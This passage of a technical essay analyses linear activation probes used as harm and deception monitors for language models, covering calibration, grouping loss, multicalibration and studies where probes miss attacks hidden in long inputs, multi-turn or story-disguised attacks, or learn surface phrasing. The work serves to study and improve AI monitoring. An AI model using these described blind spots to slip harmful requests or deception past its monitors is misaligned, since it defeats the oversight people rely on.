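Noisy labels are a fault in the data, and the remedy is better labels. Suppose annotators get 10% of labels wrong at random. The recorded label is then "harmful" with probability $0.1 + 0.8\,q(x)$, and even a flexible predictor trained on these labels will learn this quantity instead of $q(x)$. Noise can also cause misspecification, because a curve confined between 10% and 90% isn't logistic even if $q$ is.

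Distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe is trained on and the data it is used on. If only the mix of inputs changes, a correctly specified probe with plenty of varied training data stays right, because its formula is right for each input. A misspecified probe can get worse, because the weights that fit best depend on the mix.

### What training converges to

Developers usually fit a probe by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, found that even when the model is wrong, the estimates converge to a definite limit under fairly general conditions. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short derivation, and *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026) covers the logistic case.

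With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,q\ln q_w + (1-q)\ln(1-q_w)\,\big].$$

Putting $q$ in place of $q_w$ gives the highest value this expression can take, and that value doesn't depend on $w$. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the shortfall from it:

$$D(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,q\ln\frac{q}{q_w} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_w}\Big].$$

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only if $q_w = q$. Training therefore converges to the member of the family closest to the true $q$, averaged over the training inputs.

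Averaging gives rare harms little weight. If a probe predicts a 4% chance of harm for a type of request that is harmful 60% of the time, the divergence for that type is about 1.27, which is large. But if such requests make up one in a thousand training examples, they add only 0.0013 to the average, and a small improvement on ordinary requests can outweigh them. *Wrong Model, Right Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on spatial statistics, therefore defines the best fit relative to the places where people will use the model, which can differ from the places that supplied the data.

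The fitted weights also satisfy a set of equations that make the probe look better than it is. At the optimum, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is zero, which gives

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - q_w(x_i)\big)\,x_{ik} = 0 \quad\text{for every feature } k ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The constant term counts as a feature that is always 1, so the average prediction equals the share of harmful examples. For a yes/no feature, such as whether the request contains code, the equation covers only the examples that have the feature. The average prediction among requests with code is therefore exactly right, and by subtraction so is the average among requests without code.

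This holds on the training data even if the model is wrong. It holds approximately on new data from the same source, or if the developer adds a mild penalty on large weights. Comparing predicted and actual harm rates, overall and for each feature, is therefore mostly a check that the optimiser worked.

### A combination missing from the training data

Suppose a request has feature A if it asks how a security flaw works, and feature B if it names a company's live server. Suppose also that 1% of requests with neither feature are harmful, compared with 2% of those with exactly one and 60% of those with both.

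If the training data contain no requests with both, a logistic model has three groups to fit and three numbers to fit them with, a constant and two weights. It fits perfectly. Going from neither feature to one multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.02, and since the model adds log-odds, having both features multiplies them by 2.02 twice:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 2.02^2 \approx 0.041 ,$$

which is a probability of about 4%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule sets the threshold at 10%, and the system lets through requests that are harmful 60% of the time.

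No test on the training distribution could have revealed this, because the model is correct for every input that occurs there. It is misspecified only when the distribution also includes the fourth group, requests with both features. The table shows how the fit changes with that group's share of requests. In the middle row, 89.9% of examples have neither feature, 5% have only the first, and 5% have only the second. In the last row, the four groups are equally large.

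| Share of training data with both features | Prediction for neither (true rate 1%) | Prediction for exactly one (2%) | Prediction for both (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 9% |
| 1 in 4 | 0.06% | 2.9% | 59% |

A few examples of the combination aren't enough to correct the prediction. When the combination makes up 1 in 1,000 requests, the model still predicts only 9% for it, even with unlimited data. The feature-by-feature check doesn't reveal this error, because the predicted and actual rates among requests with feature A are both 3.1%. When the combination makes up a quarter of the data, the prediction for it is nearly right, but the prediction for requests with neither feature is about 16 times too low. At a 10% threshold, that error changes no decisions.

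A linear predictor works for the last row because "both together" is linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum and a threshold can pick out exactly the requests with both features. For example, the predictor can count the features and flag any total above 1.5. The harm is compositional, since it comes from combining parts that are nearly harmless alone, but a linear predictor can learn it if the developer collects enough examples of the combination.

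### Harm when exactly one feature is present

An AI agent that does a bank's bookkeeping moves money by debiting one account (step A) and crediting another (step B). Doing both is a normal transfer and doing neither changes nothing, but doing just one corrupts the books. Suppose 60% of actions with exactly one step cause harm, and the rest are corrected later before they do. Of the actions with both steps or neither, 2% cause harm. The four combinations of A and B are equally common.

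No weighted sum can separate the dangerous actions from the safe ones. Suppose step A has weight $a$, step B has weight $b$, and the system flags totals above $\theta$. To flag each step alone, the system needs $a > \theta$ and $b > \theta$, so $a + b > 2\theta$. To pass an action with neither step, it needs $\theta \ge 0$, so $2\theta \ge \theta$. Therefore $a + b > \theta$, and the system also flags the normal transfer, which contains both steps.

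Half of the actions with step A cause harm 60% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, so their average is 31%. The average is also 31% for actions without A, for actions with B, and for actions without B. The fitting equations require the predictions to match these averages, and the only additive model that does so has both weights at zero and gives every action a score of 0.31.

This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. It gives every action the same probability of harm, even though it was fit by maximum likelihood to unlimited, correctly labelled data.

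The average squared error of 0.214 doesn't reveal the problem either. It would be the same if every action really had a 31% chance of causing harm, in which case no better predictor would exist. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a training loss can't distinguish a random world from an orderly one whose pattern the chosen family of models can't represent. The low AUROC is a warning sign, but it would also be 0.5 in the random world.

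A developer who knows what is missing can easily fix this by adding a third feature that is 1 only when both steps are present. The model then has four parameters for four groups, so it can fit any rates. But a probe on 4,000 activations has almost 8 million possible pairs, far more than the labelled examples a developer is likely to have. A language model might also compute "exactly one step" itself and represent it along a single direction in its activations, in which case a linear probe could read it directly. Whether a linear predictor can represent a harm therefore depends on the features as well as on the harm.

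### What the two kinds of error cost

A score can be wrong through miscalibration or through grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. In symbols, the grouping loss at score $s$ is

$$GL(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big[\,q(x) \mid s(x) = s\,\big].$$

In the bookkeeping example, the true probabilities are 0.29 above or below the average, so the grouping loss is $0.29^2 = 0.0841$.

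Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out how much such errors cost. They compare a system's decisions with those of someone who knows $q(x)$ and call the extra expected cost the regret. The regret splits into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping. Let $c(s)$ be the share of cases with score $s$ that are harmful, $t$ the threshold from the cost rule, and $U_\Delta$ the cost of a false alarm plus the cost of a miss. The miscalibration part is

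$$R_{CL}(s) = U_\Delta\,|c(s) - t|$$

if the system makes the wrong decision for the group as a whole, and zero otherwise. In the earlier example of requests that score 0.005 but are harmful 2% of the time, a system with a threshold of 0.01 has a regret of $0.01\,U_\Delta$ on each of them, the cost of one false alarm. Lowering the threshold on the raw score to 0.005 removes this regret. As long as $c(s)$ never falls when the score rises, some threshold removes all regret from miscalibration.

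No threshold can remove the regret from grouping, because a threshold treats all cases with the same score alike. This part depends on how the true probabilities spread around $c$. Their variance alone gives only bounds:

$$U_\Delta\,\big[GL - V_{\min}\big]_+ \;\le\; R_{GL} \;\le\; \tfrac12 U_\Delta\Big(\sqrt{GL + (c-t)^2} - |c-t|\Big).$$

The subscript + replaces negative values with zero. $V_{\min}$ is the largest variance possible without any wrong decisions. It equals $(1-c)(c-t)$ if $c \ge t$, and $c(t-c)$ otherwise.

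With $t = 0.5$, the bookkeeping predictor passes every action. Someone who knew the true rates would block the half of the actions with a 60% risk and gain $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ on each, so the regret is $0.05\,U_\Delta$ per action. $V_{\min}$ is $0.31 \times 0.19 = 0.0589$, which gives a lower bound of 0.025, and the upper bound is 0.078. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Threshold $t$ | Decision for every action | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
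|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | block | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |
| 0.05 | block | 0 | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| 0.31 | block | 0.084 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | pass | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.078 |

*Regret and bounds in units of $U_\Delta$.*

The grouping loss is the same in every row, but the regret is highest where the threshold equals the calibrated score. There $V_{\min}$ is zero, so any variation in the true probabilities leads to wrong decisions. Far from the threshold, the hidden variation may not matter. At $t = 0.01$, for example, even the safest actions have a 2% risk, so the best possible system would also block everything. Recalibration is least useful close to the decision boundary, because the average there is already about right and most of the remaining error is in the variation around it.

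### The regret in hate-speech classifiers

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these formulas on six language models trained to detect hate speech, using 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They estimated the two parts of the regret, applied nine methods for improving the predictors, and checked whether the estimates matched the resulting gains.

For miscalibration, the estimated regret explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression helped. Isotonic regression recalibrates a predictor by fitting a never-decreasing curve from scores to probabilities. Four standard measures of calibration error, including expected calibration error (ECE), were nearly useless for explaining this variation, since a score can be badly miscalibrated without changing any decision at the chosen threshold. No other recalibration method gave larger gains than isotonic regression, which was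 also at least ten times faster than the others.

Methods that use more than the score did better than those that use only the score. The estimated grouping regret explained about half of the variation in their extra gain, whereas AUROC, squared error and the calibration measures explained at most a tenth. Some of these methods need far more computing time. For example, combining the score with the original features in boosted decision trees took about ten million times as long as isotonic regression.

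Not all of this grouping loss comes from misspecification. Fine-tuning, one of the successful methods, retrained only the last layer, which is normally linear in such classifiers, so better weights within the same family were enough to produce part of the gain. The original weights came from other datasets, so distribution shift is a likely reason they were wrong.

Grouping loss is also harder to measure than calibration, because nobody observes $q(x)$. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) divides the cases with a given score into regions and compares their harm rates. This yields only a lower bound, which depends on how the cases are divided. If the developer divides the bookkeeping actions by step A alone or by B alone, both regions have a harm rate of 31% and the estimate is zero. The estimate reaches 0.0841 only if the developer divides them by the combination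 of A and B.

### Whether acting on a calibrated score is best

Developers might argue that acting on a simple predictor's score is the best decision because the score is calibrated and the threshold comes from the cost rule. This argument depends on several premises.

It assumes that the score is calibrated near the threshold and in the population where the system will be used. A low expected calibration error (ECE) on a test set doesn't establish either, but what follows assumes that the developer has checked both.

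It also assumes that calibration makes the cost rule optimal. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that it does, among all rules that use only the score. Gopalan and Hu likewise say the rule is optimal "if we are basing decisions solely on" the prediction. Calibration also makes the expected cost predictable. If both kinds of mistake have a cost of 1, a developer who passes every bookkeeping action with a score of 0.31 correctly expects an average cost of 0.31 per action. But blocking the half of those actions that is more often harmful would reduce the average to 0.21.

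The system almost always has the text as well as the score, and usually the activations, so the premise that it has only the score is weak. Ignoring the other information may be sensible, since a better judge takes more money and time, but we can't tell from calibration whether it is. We would need to estimate the grouping regret and compare it with the money and time needed to reduce it.

Finally, the argument holds only if every miss is equally harmful. If some requests with a score of 0.05 could lead to a rude message and others to a power cut, no single threshold is right for both, even if each really has a 5% chance of being harmful. The system would also need to estimate severity.

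### Multicalibration

One way to reduce grouping loss is to demand calibration within groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group $G$ in it and every score $v$,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[q(x) \mid x \in G,\; s(x) = v\big] - v\,\Big| \le \alpha ,$$

apart from a small fraction of each group. The groups may overlap, and the collection can be huge, for example every group that some combination of four attributes defines. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with fairness: a lender could give everyone in a poor district the same low score and be perfectly calibrated there, at the expense of residents who would repay. A safety developer can use the same method to find dangerous requests among those with a low score.

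They show how to turn any predictor into a multicalibrated one without increasing its squared error. If the collection includes the group "both steps" in the bookkeeping example, the flat score of 0.31 fails the test, because the harm rate in that group is 2%. If the collection includes all four combinations, the method corrects every score. But if it contains only "step A", "step B" and their opposites, the flat score is already perfectly multicalibrated, and the method changes nothing.

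Multicalibration thus corrects only the groups that someone thought to specify, and specifying very many takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 yes/no attributes, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four. The general algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, though the number of labelled examples needed grows only with its logarithm. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the number of examples by 64 in the simplest version of the bound, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues go on to improve. A group that is missing from the data, like the requests with both features in the security example, gets no correction.

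Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, made the method practical at Meta, where developers had trouble specifying groups. Their system needs only a list of features. It trains boosted decision trees, which divide cases by yes/no questions about their features, and gives them the predictor's current score as an extra feature. The trees correct the score, and the process repeats until the error on held-out data stops falling. At the optimum,

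$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,(y - s(x))\big] = 0$$

for every function $h$ that such a tree can represent. Logistic regression satisfies the same equation, but only when $h$ is one of its features or a weighted sum of them. Trees can ask about A and then about B, so the equation now covers combinations.

In live comparisons at Meta, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling, a recalibration that fits a slope and a constant to the score. Across more than 120 models on another platform, expected calibration error (ECE) improved for 86% and log loss for 88.7%. These were Meta's production models in general, so the gains for harm predictors could differ. Listing features is easier than listing groups, but it still takes foresight, because a tree can't split on whether an action includes step B if nobody records it.

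### When the model is right but overconfident

A correctly specified probe can also give misleading scores. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for logistic regression on data that follow a logistic model. If the number of features $d$ is a small but fixed fraction of the number of examples $n$, the predicted probabilities are too far from 0.5 by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

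The reason is that each fitted weight contains some chance error, and with many weights the errors add up. They turn the fitted vector $\hat w$ away from the true one, $w_\star$, by an angle $\theta$ and also make it longer. For inputs with independent, normally distributed features, the true probability of harm at a score of $p$ averages

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right],$$

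where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Both changes shrink the part of the log-odds that the score captures. $Z$ stands for the part it misses. For illustration, suppose the true weights have length 1 and the fitted ones have length 1.3 and are 35 degrees off. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a real probability of about 0.79, and a score of 0.01 to about 6%. For a cautious threshold, the error is in the dangerous direction.

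In simulations with 100 features, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every ratio they tried, from 100 examples per feature down to 4. They also found it in image classification with 25,000 pictures and 3,072 features, using the real labels. It was worse with artificial labels drawn from a logistic model, for which the fitted model was correctly specified, so overconfidence is not evidence of misspecification.

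Probes can easily have this many features. A probe with 4,000 weights, trained on the roughly 70,000 prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used, has a weight-to-prompt ratio of about 0.06, which is within the range of the simulations. With fewer examples than weights, a hyperplane can normally separate the training labels perfectly, and fitting without a penalty on large weights then pushes the scores ever closer to 0 and 1. The theorem covers only fitting without this penalty, but most developers use one, which usually reduces the problem. Activations also aren't independent normal variables, so the exact numbers don't carry over.

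Recalibration works well against this kind of error. In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) proved that a correction based on an estimate of the angle $\theta$ restores calibration, again for normally distributed inputs. Platt scaling on enough held-out data converges to the same correction if the true curve is a probit, which the logistic function closely resembles. The corrected scores get closer to the average as the angle increases.

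The angle remains after the correction, so requests with the same corrected score still have different true probabilities. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) calls calibration "only a very partial fix" for this reason. This variation is a grouping loss in a model that isn't misspecified, and it shrinks as the developer adds training data and the angle closes. In the bookkeeping example, by contrast, the flat score stays at 0.31 however much data there is. Retraining on increasingly large samples can therefore help distinguish grouping loss due to limited data from grouping loss due to misspecification, provided the samples contain the combinations that matter.

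## What linear probes catch and miss outside their training data

How well linear probes work in practice depends on what language models compute, and on whether training finds the right part of it.

### Harm as a direction

A linear probe relies on the assumption that harmfulness corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the further a text's activations lie along it, the more likely the text is to be harmful. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) points to growing evidence of exceptions. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A flat boundary can separate any one day from the rest, but it can't separate Monday and Thursday from the other five because they aren't next to each other on the circle.

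A probe's high accuracy on texts like its training data shows only that some direction separates those texts. If all the harmful training examples are questions and all the harmless ones are instructions, the direction for "question" separates them perfectly. On other texts, a probe using that direction would flag harmless questions and miss harmful instructions.

The assumption is also less restrictive than it looks, because a language model can store a combination of features, such as "exactly one step" in the bookkeeping example, as its own direction. The 2024 forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes an experiment with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The model read statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether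 a statement had exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination with no obvious use. A weighted sum of the two features alone gets at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights didn't beat 75%, so the effect depends on something the model learned. It may not be universal, since one reply reports a similar test on another model in which accuracy never rose above 75%.

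Another reply suggests that the cause is interference. If the model represents "Alice" slightly differently whenever "not" is present, and the difference is consistent, a probe can detect it.

Such combined directions can also mislead a probe. Let $a$ be 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, and let $b$ be 1 for prose and −1 for code. Suppose the model stores $a$ along one direction with strength $k$, and the product $ab$ along another with strength 1. If the training data are all prose, $ab$ always equals $a$, so both directions separate the examples perfectly. A probe with the usual penalty on large weights will use both, in proportion to their strengths, and its score is proportional to

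$$k^2 a + ab = (k^2 + b)\,a .$$

The probe's score is $(k^2+1)\,a$ on prose but $(k^2-1)\,a$ on code. If $k = 1$, all code scores zero and the probe can only guess, even though code never appeared in training and so had no correlation with harm there. If $k = 3$, scores on code are 80% as large as on prose. Some people replied that basic features are normally much stronger than combinations, which would explain why probes often work on new data. In the experiment, a probe for whether a statement is true transferred well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements, but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

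### High-stakes requests

The most encouraging results come from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o generated the training texts by inventing situations and then writing requests to fit them, in various tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "trivial". They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, which included medical records, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

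The best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, the part of the data from outside the training set that the researchers used to choose between designs. On the test data, probes ranked requests about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. The best design learned how much weight to give each token, so it wasn't purely linear, but a plain average over tokens did almost as well.

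At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes requests, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could serve as the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users.

The study's design also made the task easier. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so both used the same standard for "high-stakes". The researchers discarded every example with an intermediate rating or an uncertain label, which removed most of the cases near the real boundary. The results are therefore good evidence that a probe can carry over to new subjects and styles, but little evidence about how it handles borderline requests. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they ranked requests better than Llama 3.3 70B did when prompted directly.

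### Attacks in long inputs and long conversations

In a harder test, Kramár and colleagues had their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, including some hidden in long inputs full of ordinary code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers trained all but one of the probes only on much shorter texts, and chose all the thresholds on short texts. The table shows some of the results.

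| Predictor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 1.3% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
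| Attention within 10-token windows | 3.0% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 32.1% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 0.7% |

The percentages for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 conversations. Small differences in that column therefore mean little, but the gap between 75% (46 conversations) and 8% (5 conversations) is large enough to matter.

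The probe in the top row fails on long inputs because averaging dilutes the attack. Suppose each token of a 200-token attack scores 10 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. By itself, the attack has an average score of 10. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is

$$-1 + \frac{200}{900{,}000}\times 11 \approx -0.998 ,$$

which is almost the same as for code with no attack in it.

The probe in the next row is trained the same way but combines the token scores differently. It computes a moving average in which each new token counts for half and everything before it for the other half, then takes the highest value the average reaches. The last five tokens make up 97% of the average, so a short attack stands out however much code surrounds it. The drop in missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7% shows that the linear scores of individual tokens already contained the signal, and that averaging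 over the whole text had hidden it.

When a probe scores a text by its highest-scoring position, longer texts are more likely to cause false alarms. If each position independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless text with 1,000 positions has a 0.1% chance of causing one, and a harmless text with 900,000 positions has a 59% chance. A threshold that works on short texts is therefore far too low for long ones. Harmless security conversations are even more prone to false alarms because they contain many alarming words in addition to being long.

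Taking the maximum over tokens isn't always better than averaging, even apart from false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with probes that take all tokens into account, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it, whereas a hidden attack may occupy only a few lines.

Attention probes try to learn which tokens matter. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a vector $y_j$, and the probe then computes a weighted average of token scores:

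$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\; v^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}} .$$

The vector $v$ determines each token's score and $q$ determines its weight. The probes in the study add up several such averages, called heads. Each head is still an average, so ordinary tokens can still dilute an attack. Suppose $q^\top y$ is 3 higher for attack tokens than for ordinary ones, so that each attack token counts about 20 times as much. In a text with 200 attack tokens and 200 ordinary ones, the attack gets 95% of the weight. Among 900,000 ordinary tokens, it gets less than half a percent. Training on short texts did not require the probe to learn a bigger difference, and it missed 87.9% of long attacks. Including long inputs in the training data reduced this to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much.

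Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the probe. Using only the highest token score for each head almost eliminated missed long attacks, but it also flagged 7.8% of harmless long inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. Averaging scores within windows of ten tokens and then taking the highest average worked better, since one odd token has less influence on a window. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, tried about 2,500 designs and also found ones that take maxima.

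These designs largely solve the problem of length but still miss about a quarter to a third of multi-turn attacks. The window-based probe also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story. Google drew on this work for the probes it now uses on Gemini. The paper also tests passing uncertain cases to a language model.

### Learning the dataset instead of the harm

Length is an obvious difference between training and use, but in *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found equally large failures on short prompts. Following earlier papers, they trained probes on harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and harmful examples from one other dataset. They did this for seven language models and tested the probes on three unseen datasets. The table gives the range over the seven models.

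| Source of harmful training examples | Accuracy on similar data | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as drops of 15 to 99 points, but on Dolly some drops are only 4 or 5 points. The severe failures are all on harmful prompts, where accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe catches.

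On six of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. The low catch rates therefore can't be due only to a badly placed threshold on a probe that still ranked prompts well. The probe likely did this badly partly because its harmful training examples were questions, while the harmless ones were mostly instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of harmful instructions, which look more like the harmless training examples.

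Several controls support the idea that the probes relied on surface patterns. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on data like its training data. Surface patterns are therefore enough to separate the classes in these datasets, but this doesn't show that the probes use them.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the harmful prompts with harmless content but kept their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of it as harmless, so they were evidently responding to the phrasing. They also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary, such as a question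 about how to kill a Python process.

This behaviour is unsurprising because the training data contained no harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, so training did not penalise the probe for classifying requests by style instead of harm.

Three of the language models classified at least 96.5% of the original harmful and harmless prompts correctly when asked directly, so they can detect this kind of harm. Even a better probe might not have found the answer in the activations that Wang and colleagues used, because a model might compute whether a prompt is harmful only when asked.

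### Whether linearity is to blame

Wang and colleagues' evidence better supports the conclusion that shallow pattern-matching is inherent to probes with such narrow training data than their broader conclusion that it is inherent to probing. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't help, and all the classifiers they tried were only about 23% to 30% accurate on the rewritten prompts. Reading a different layer of the language model also made little difference.

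A probe trained on more varied data did much better. Oldfield and colleagues trained a linear probe on WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 prompts that includes many disguised attacks. On Gemma 3 27B, it caught 99% of 200 HarmBench prompts, while the probes of Wang and colleagues on the same model caught 0% and 16.5% of their HarmBench prompts. The probes also differ in which layer they read and whether they average over tokens, but the wider variety of training examples is the most plausible explanation for the gap.

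A catch rate of 99% on a test with no harmless prompts doesn't show that a probe can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The same probe flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 32.6% of harmless texts in an OpenAI moderation dataset. Oldfield and colleagues attribute most such errors to different standards of harm. For example, ToxicChat counts a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but their more flexible probes flagged it. Changing a probe's form would not resolve a disagreement about what it should flag.

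Kramár and colleagues report more mixed results. For long attacks, either adding long inputs to the training data or changing how the probe combines tokens was enough. A probe that combines tokens well can extrapolate from short examples; otherwise it needs training examples of every length it will be used on. For multi-turn attacks, the probe's design mattered even when the training set included such attacks. The averaged linear probe missed 63% of new ones, while the attention probe missed 36%.

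### Curved boundaries and several flat ones

If linearity were the main problem, more flexible probes should do much better. Oldfield and colleagues test this with polynomials. Their probe starts with the usual weighted sum of the averaged activations $z$ and adds terms of higher degree:

$$P(z) = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\,\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{r}^{(k)}\big(u_{r}^{(k)\top} z\big)^k .$$

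Degree-2 terms multiply pairs of activations, degree-3 terms multiply three, and so on. A single degree-2 term, $(a-b)^2$, would solve the bookkeeping example, since it is 1 when exactly one step is present and 0 otherwise. The method builds the weights from 64 vectors per degree to avoid needing a separate weight for every pair. On Gemma 3 27B, the whole polynomial has about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

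The developer trains the polynomial one degree at a time, first fitting the linear probe and freezing its weights, then fitting the terms of degree 2 to improve the result, freezing those, and so on. Evaluation can therefore stop after any degree and still give a usable score, so the developer can choose how much computation to use on each prompt.

The gains on WildGuardMix are small. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

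| Language model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.8 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The polynomial improves on the linear probe's test score by at most 1.4 points. The linear probe scores 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, and the polynomial drops by about the same amount. The validation prompts are a random part of the training set, while the test prompts are a separate collection, so even this modest change of data lowers the score far more than using a linear probe instead of a polynomial does.

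Some improvements were larger than the average. The polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe for two kinds of harm, exposing private information about individuals and social stereotyping. On ToxicChat, it flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and caught slightly more harmful ones.

Another approach keeps the boundaries flat but uses several of them. In the method of *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), the safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) writes it as

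$$S = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\big\{z : \varphi_k^\top z \le \xi_k\big\} ,$$

where $z$ is now a vector that a learned function computes from the activations. Each of the $K$ constraints is a linear probe with its own threshold, and a text counts as safe only if it satisfies all of them. Training pushes harmful examples to violate at least one constraint by a set margin and keeps safe examples inside every constraint by the same margin. An additional term discourages the method from relying on only a few constraints. The language model itself doesn't change.

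The two constraints $a - b \le \tfrac12$ and $b - a \le \tfrac12$ are enough for the bookkeeping example. Actions with both steps or neither satisfy both constraints, while an action with only one step violates one of them. With enough constraints, a polytope can represent any rule about yes/no features, because each harmful combination is a corner that one constraint can cut off without removing any other corner.

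Graded features are harder for a polytope to handle, because a polytope that contains two points also contains every point on the line between them. If a text is harmless when some feature is very weak or very strong but harmful in between, no number of constraints on that feature will separate the harmful texts from the harmless ones, unless the learned function first transforms the feature suitably. The approach also depends on the training data, as a single probe does. Each constraint excludes harmful examples that the developer had, and a new kind of harmful text may satisfy all of them.

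### Better directions from the same activations

A developer can test whether linearity is the problem by training a new linear probe on labelled examples from the setting where the old one failed. If the new probe does well, a suitable direction exists, and the old training data led to a different one.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests how well probes that detect deception by a language model work outside their training data. The standard probe learns from simple factual statements. The model receives each statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and the probe learns to distinguish the two cases. On ten more realistic datasets, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. For nine of the ten, a linear probe trained on part of the dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest.

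So the probes did well on those datasets despite being linear. But Wang and colleagues also saw near-perfect accuracy when training and test data matched, and their probes had learned surface patterns. The figure of 0.993 shows that some direction separates honest from deceptive answers in each dataset, but it doesn't show that this direction represents deception.

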